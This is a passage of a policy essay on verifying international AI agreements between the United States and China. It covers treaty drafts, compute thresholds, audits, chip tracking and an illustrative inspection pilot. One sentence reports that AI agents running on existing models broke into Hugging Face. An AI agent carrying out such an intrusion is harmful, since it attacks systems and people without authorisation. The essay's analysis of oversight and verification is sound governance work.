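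The reward for joining is therefore access to chips, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology. That could persuade a country such as Brazil or Indonesia, but the offer is weaker for the United States, which already makes or controls many of these chips, and for China, which is building its own chip industry. Beijing would want the United States to end its export controls in return for signing, which brings back the trade of chips for safety. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase. If only this group were allowed to train frontier models, the inequality of the NPT would return, and China would be among the countries that had to abstain.

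The MIRI draft treats the United States and China more equally, since it forbids both to build superintelligence, but it gives those two more power than other countries. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that can amend the treaty by itself, and inspectors from both would have to approve any medium-sized training run anywhere. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members. India's objections to the NPT would also apply to this treaty, as would the complaint that two countries are deciding matters in private.

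The council's weakness that matters more for verification is that an inspection at short notice would need its consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the treaty banning chemical weapons, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. An AI agreement between rivals should copy that rule, because a country is most likely to refuse an inspection when one is most needed.

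Some proposals would allow large training runs if they pass a review. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compared proposals made since 2023 and found that most use a computing threshold to decide which models need scrutiny. The thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Several proposals would move development above a higher threshold into a joint international laboratory.

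Scholefield and colleagues then propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". Above a certain threshold, auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and how the company is run. A network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable. A government might accept this more readily than a ban because its companies could keep working as long as they passed the audits.

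Inspectors would have a harder question to answer under a conditional treaty than under a ban. Under a ban, they have to establish whether someone used more than a certain amount of computing. Under a conditional treaty, they have to judge whether a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues report that experts consider this kind of safety testing immature. Britain's AI safety institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that scores badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that scores well may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. American and Chinese auditors could disagree in good faith about the same results, and each government would suspect the other's auditors of protecting their own country's companies.

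The institutes would also need powers that most of them lack, and their network would have to include China. For now, the conditional treaty is most useful as a guide to what the institutes should learn to measure.

### Can anyone count AI?

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, and the physicist Michael Hochberg reject the whole approach in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that governments mistake AI for a class of weapons that fits the "count-and-cap verification logic" of arms control. A missile has one purpose, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in what the country owns. In their view, computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They disclose that the AI model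 Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case, working from a conversation with one of them.

The usual reply is that even if intelligence can't be counted, chips can, because they are physical objects, frontier developers need thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. Belfield points out that each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips. Dodge and Hochberg themselves partly accept this, since they want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud computing, which it can't do well without knowing where the chips go.

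They are right, though, that counting chips reveals little about what people do with them. A limit on training covers the creation of new models but not the use of existing ones, which Scher and colleagues admit is much harder to monitor. In August 2025 they did not think existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, so they could concentrate on training. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face a year later were running on models OpenAI had already trained, and no limit on new training would have stopped them. As governments wait, more of the danger will come from models that already exist.

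In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) considers computing power too broad a category to give effective control by itself, and she fears that strict limits on chips would encourage smuggling. She would regulate the software connections through which advanced models reach other services, and let a new international body suspend developers that broke the rules. This would address how people use models, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download and run.

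Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is more serious than their technical one. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would force American companies to comply. Verification is meant to catch such cheating, but detection helps only if someone acts on it. Dodge and Hochberg note that between the world wars, other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective. The MIRI draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on data centres, which the other members promise not to treat as aggression. It is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping that promise after an attack on its own soil. Between those two countries, the realistic penalty for cheating is that the other side also stops complying. That may be enough if both fear an unrestrained race and neither could gain a decisive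 lead before the other found out.

Counting chips is a reasonable basis for limiting large training runs as long as those runs need many chips, but it is a poor way to control how people use AI. It will become less useful for both purposes if algorithms keep improving at the present rate.

### What a dialogue can do before any treaty

Governments can start verification without agreeing to any limits. Scher and colleagues describe one possible gradual path, without recommending it. The United States and China would start by tracking chips at home and sharing a little of what they learn. Later they would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems. These would include each system's purpose and the location of its data centres, but not its weights or algorithms. The two countries would also tell each other in advance about very large training runs, much as the signatories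 of the Helsinki Final Act announced military manoeuvres.

A government gives away almost nothing by listing the largest data centres, because they are visible from space and often in the news. Advance notice of a training run is more sensitive because it can reveal a company's plans, so officials could begin by giving a size range and the month instead of the exact size and date.

Research needs to start early because a summit can't speed it up. Scher and Thiergart name several things that take years to develop, including secure processors and data centres that both sides trust. An estimate from early 2024 was that the best secure chips would take two to five years, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since then. The two governments could fund this work separately and publish the designs, so that each could look for weaknesses in the other's.

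They could also test the methods together on systems that hold no secrets. The following pilot is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

1. Each country sends engineers to a small data centre in a third country, such as Singapore, that runs only models whose weights are already public.
2. The operator declares its chips, and the engineers check a random sample against the list.
3. They limit the network between groups of chips and measure how much this slows permitted work.
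4. For a month, the operator mixes a few harmless practice training runs with its ordinary jobs, without telling the engineers when.
5. The engineers try to identify the practice runs, first from power use and network traffic alone and then by repeating some of the logged jobs.
6. Both countries publish how many runs the engineers missed and how many ordinary jobs they wrongly reported.

A pilot like this would show how often the methods fail when nobody is trying to deceive the inspectors, and how much access the engineers needed to do better. It would not show whether the methods could catch a government that was trying hard to deceive them. If the engineers could recognise training from network traffic alone, negotiators could leave the model's code out of a future agreement. If they had to repeat the jobs, both governments would learn early that verifying a limit means letting foreigners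 handle some of their most closely guarded software.
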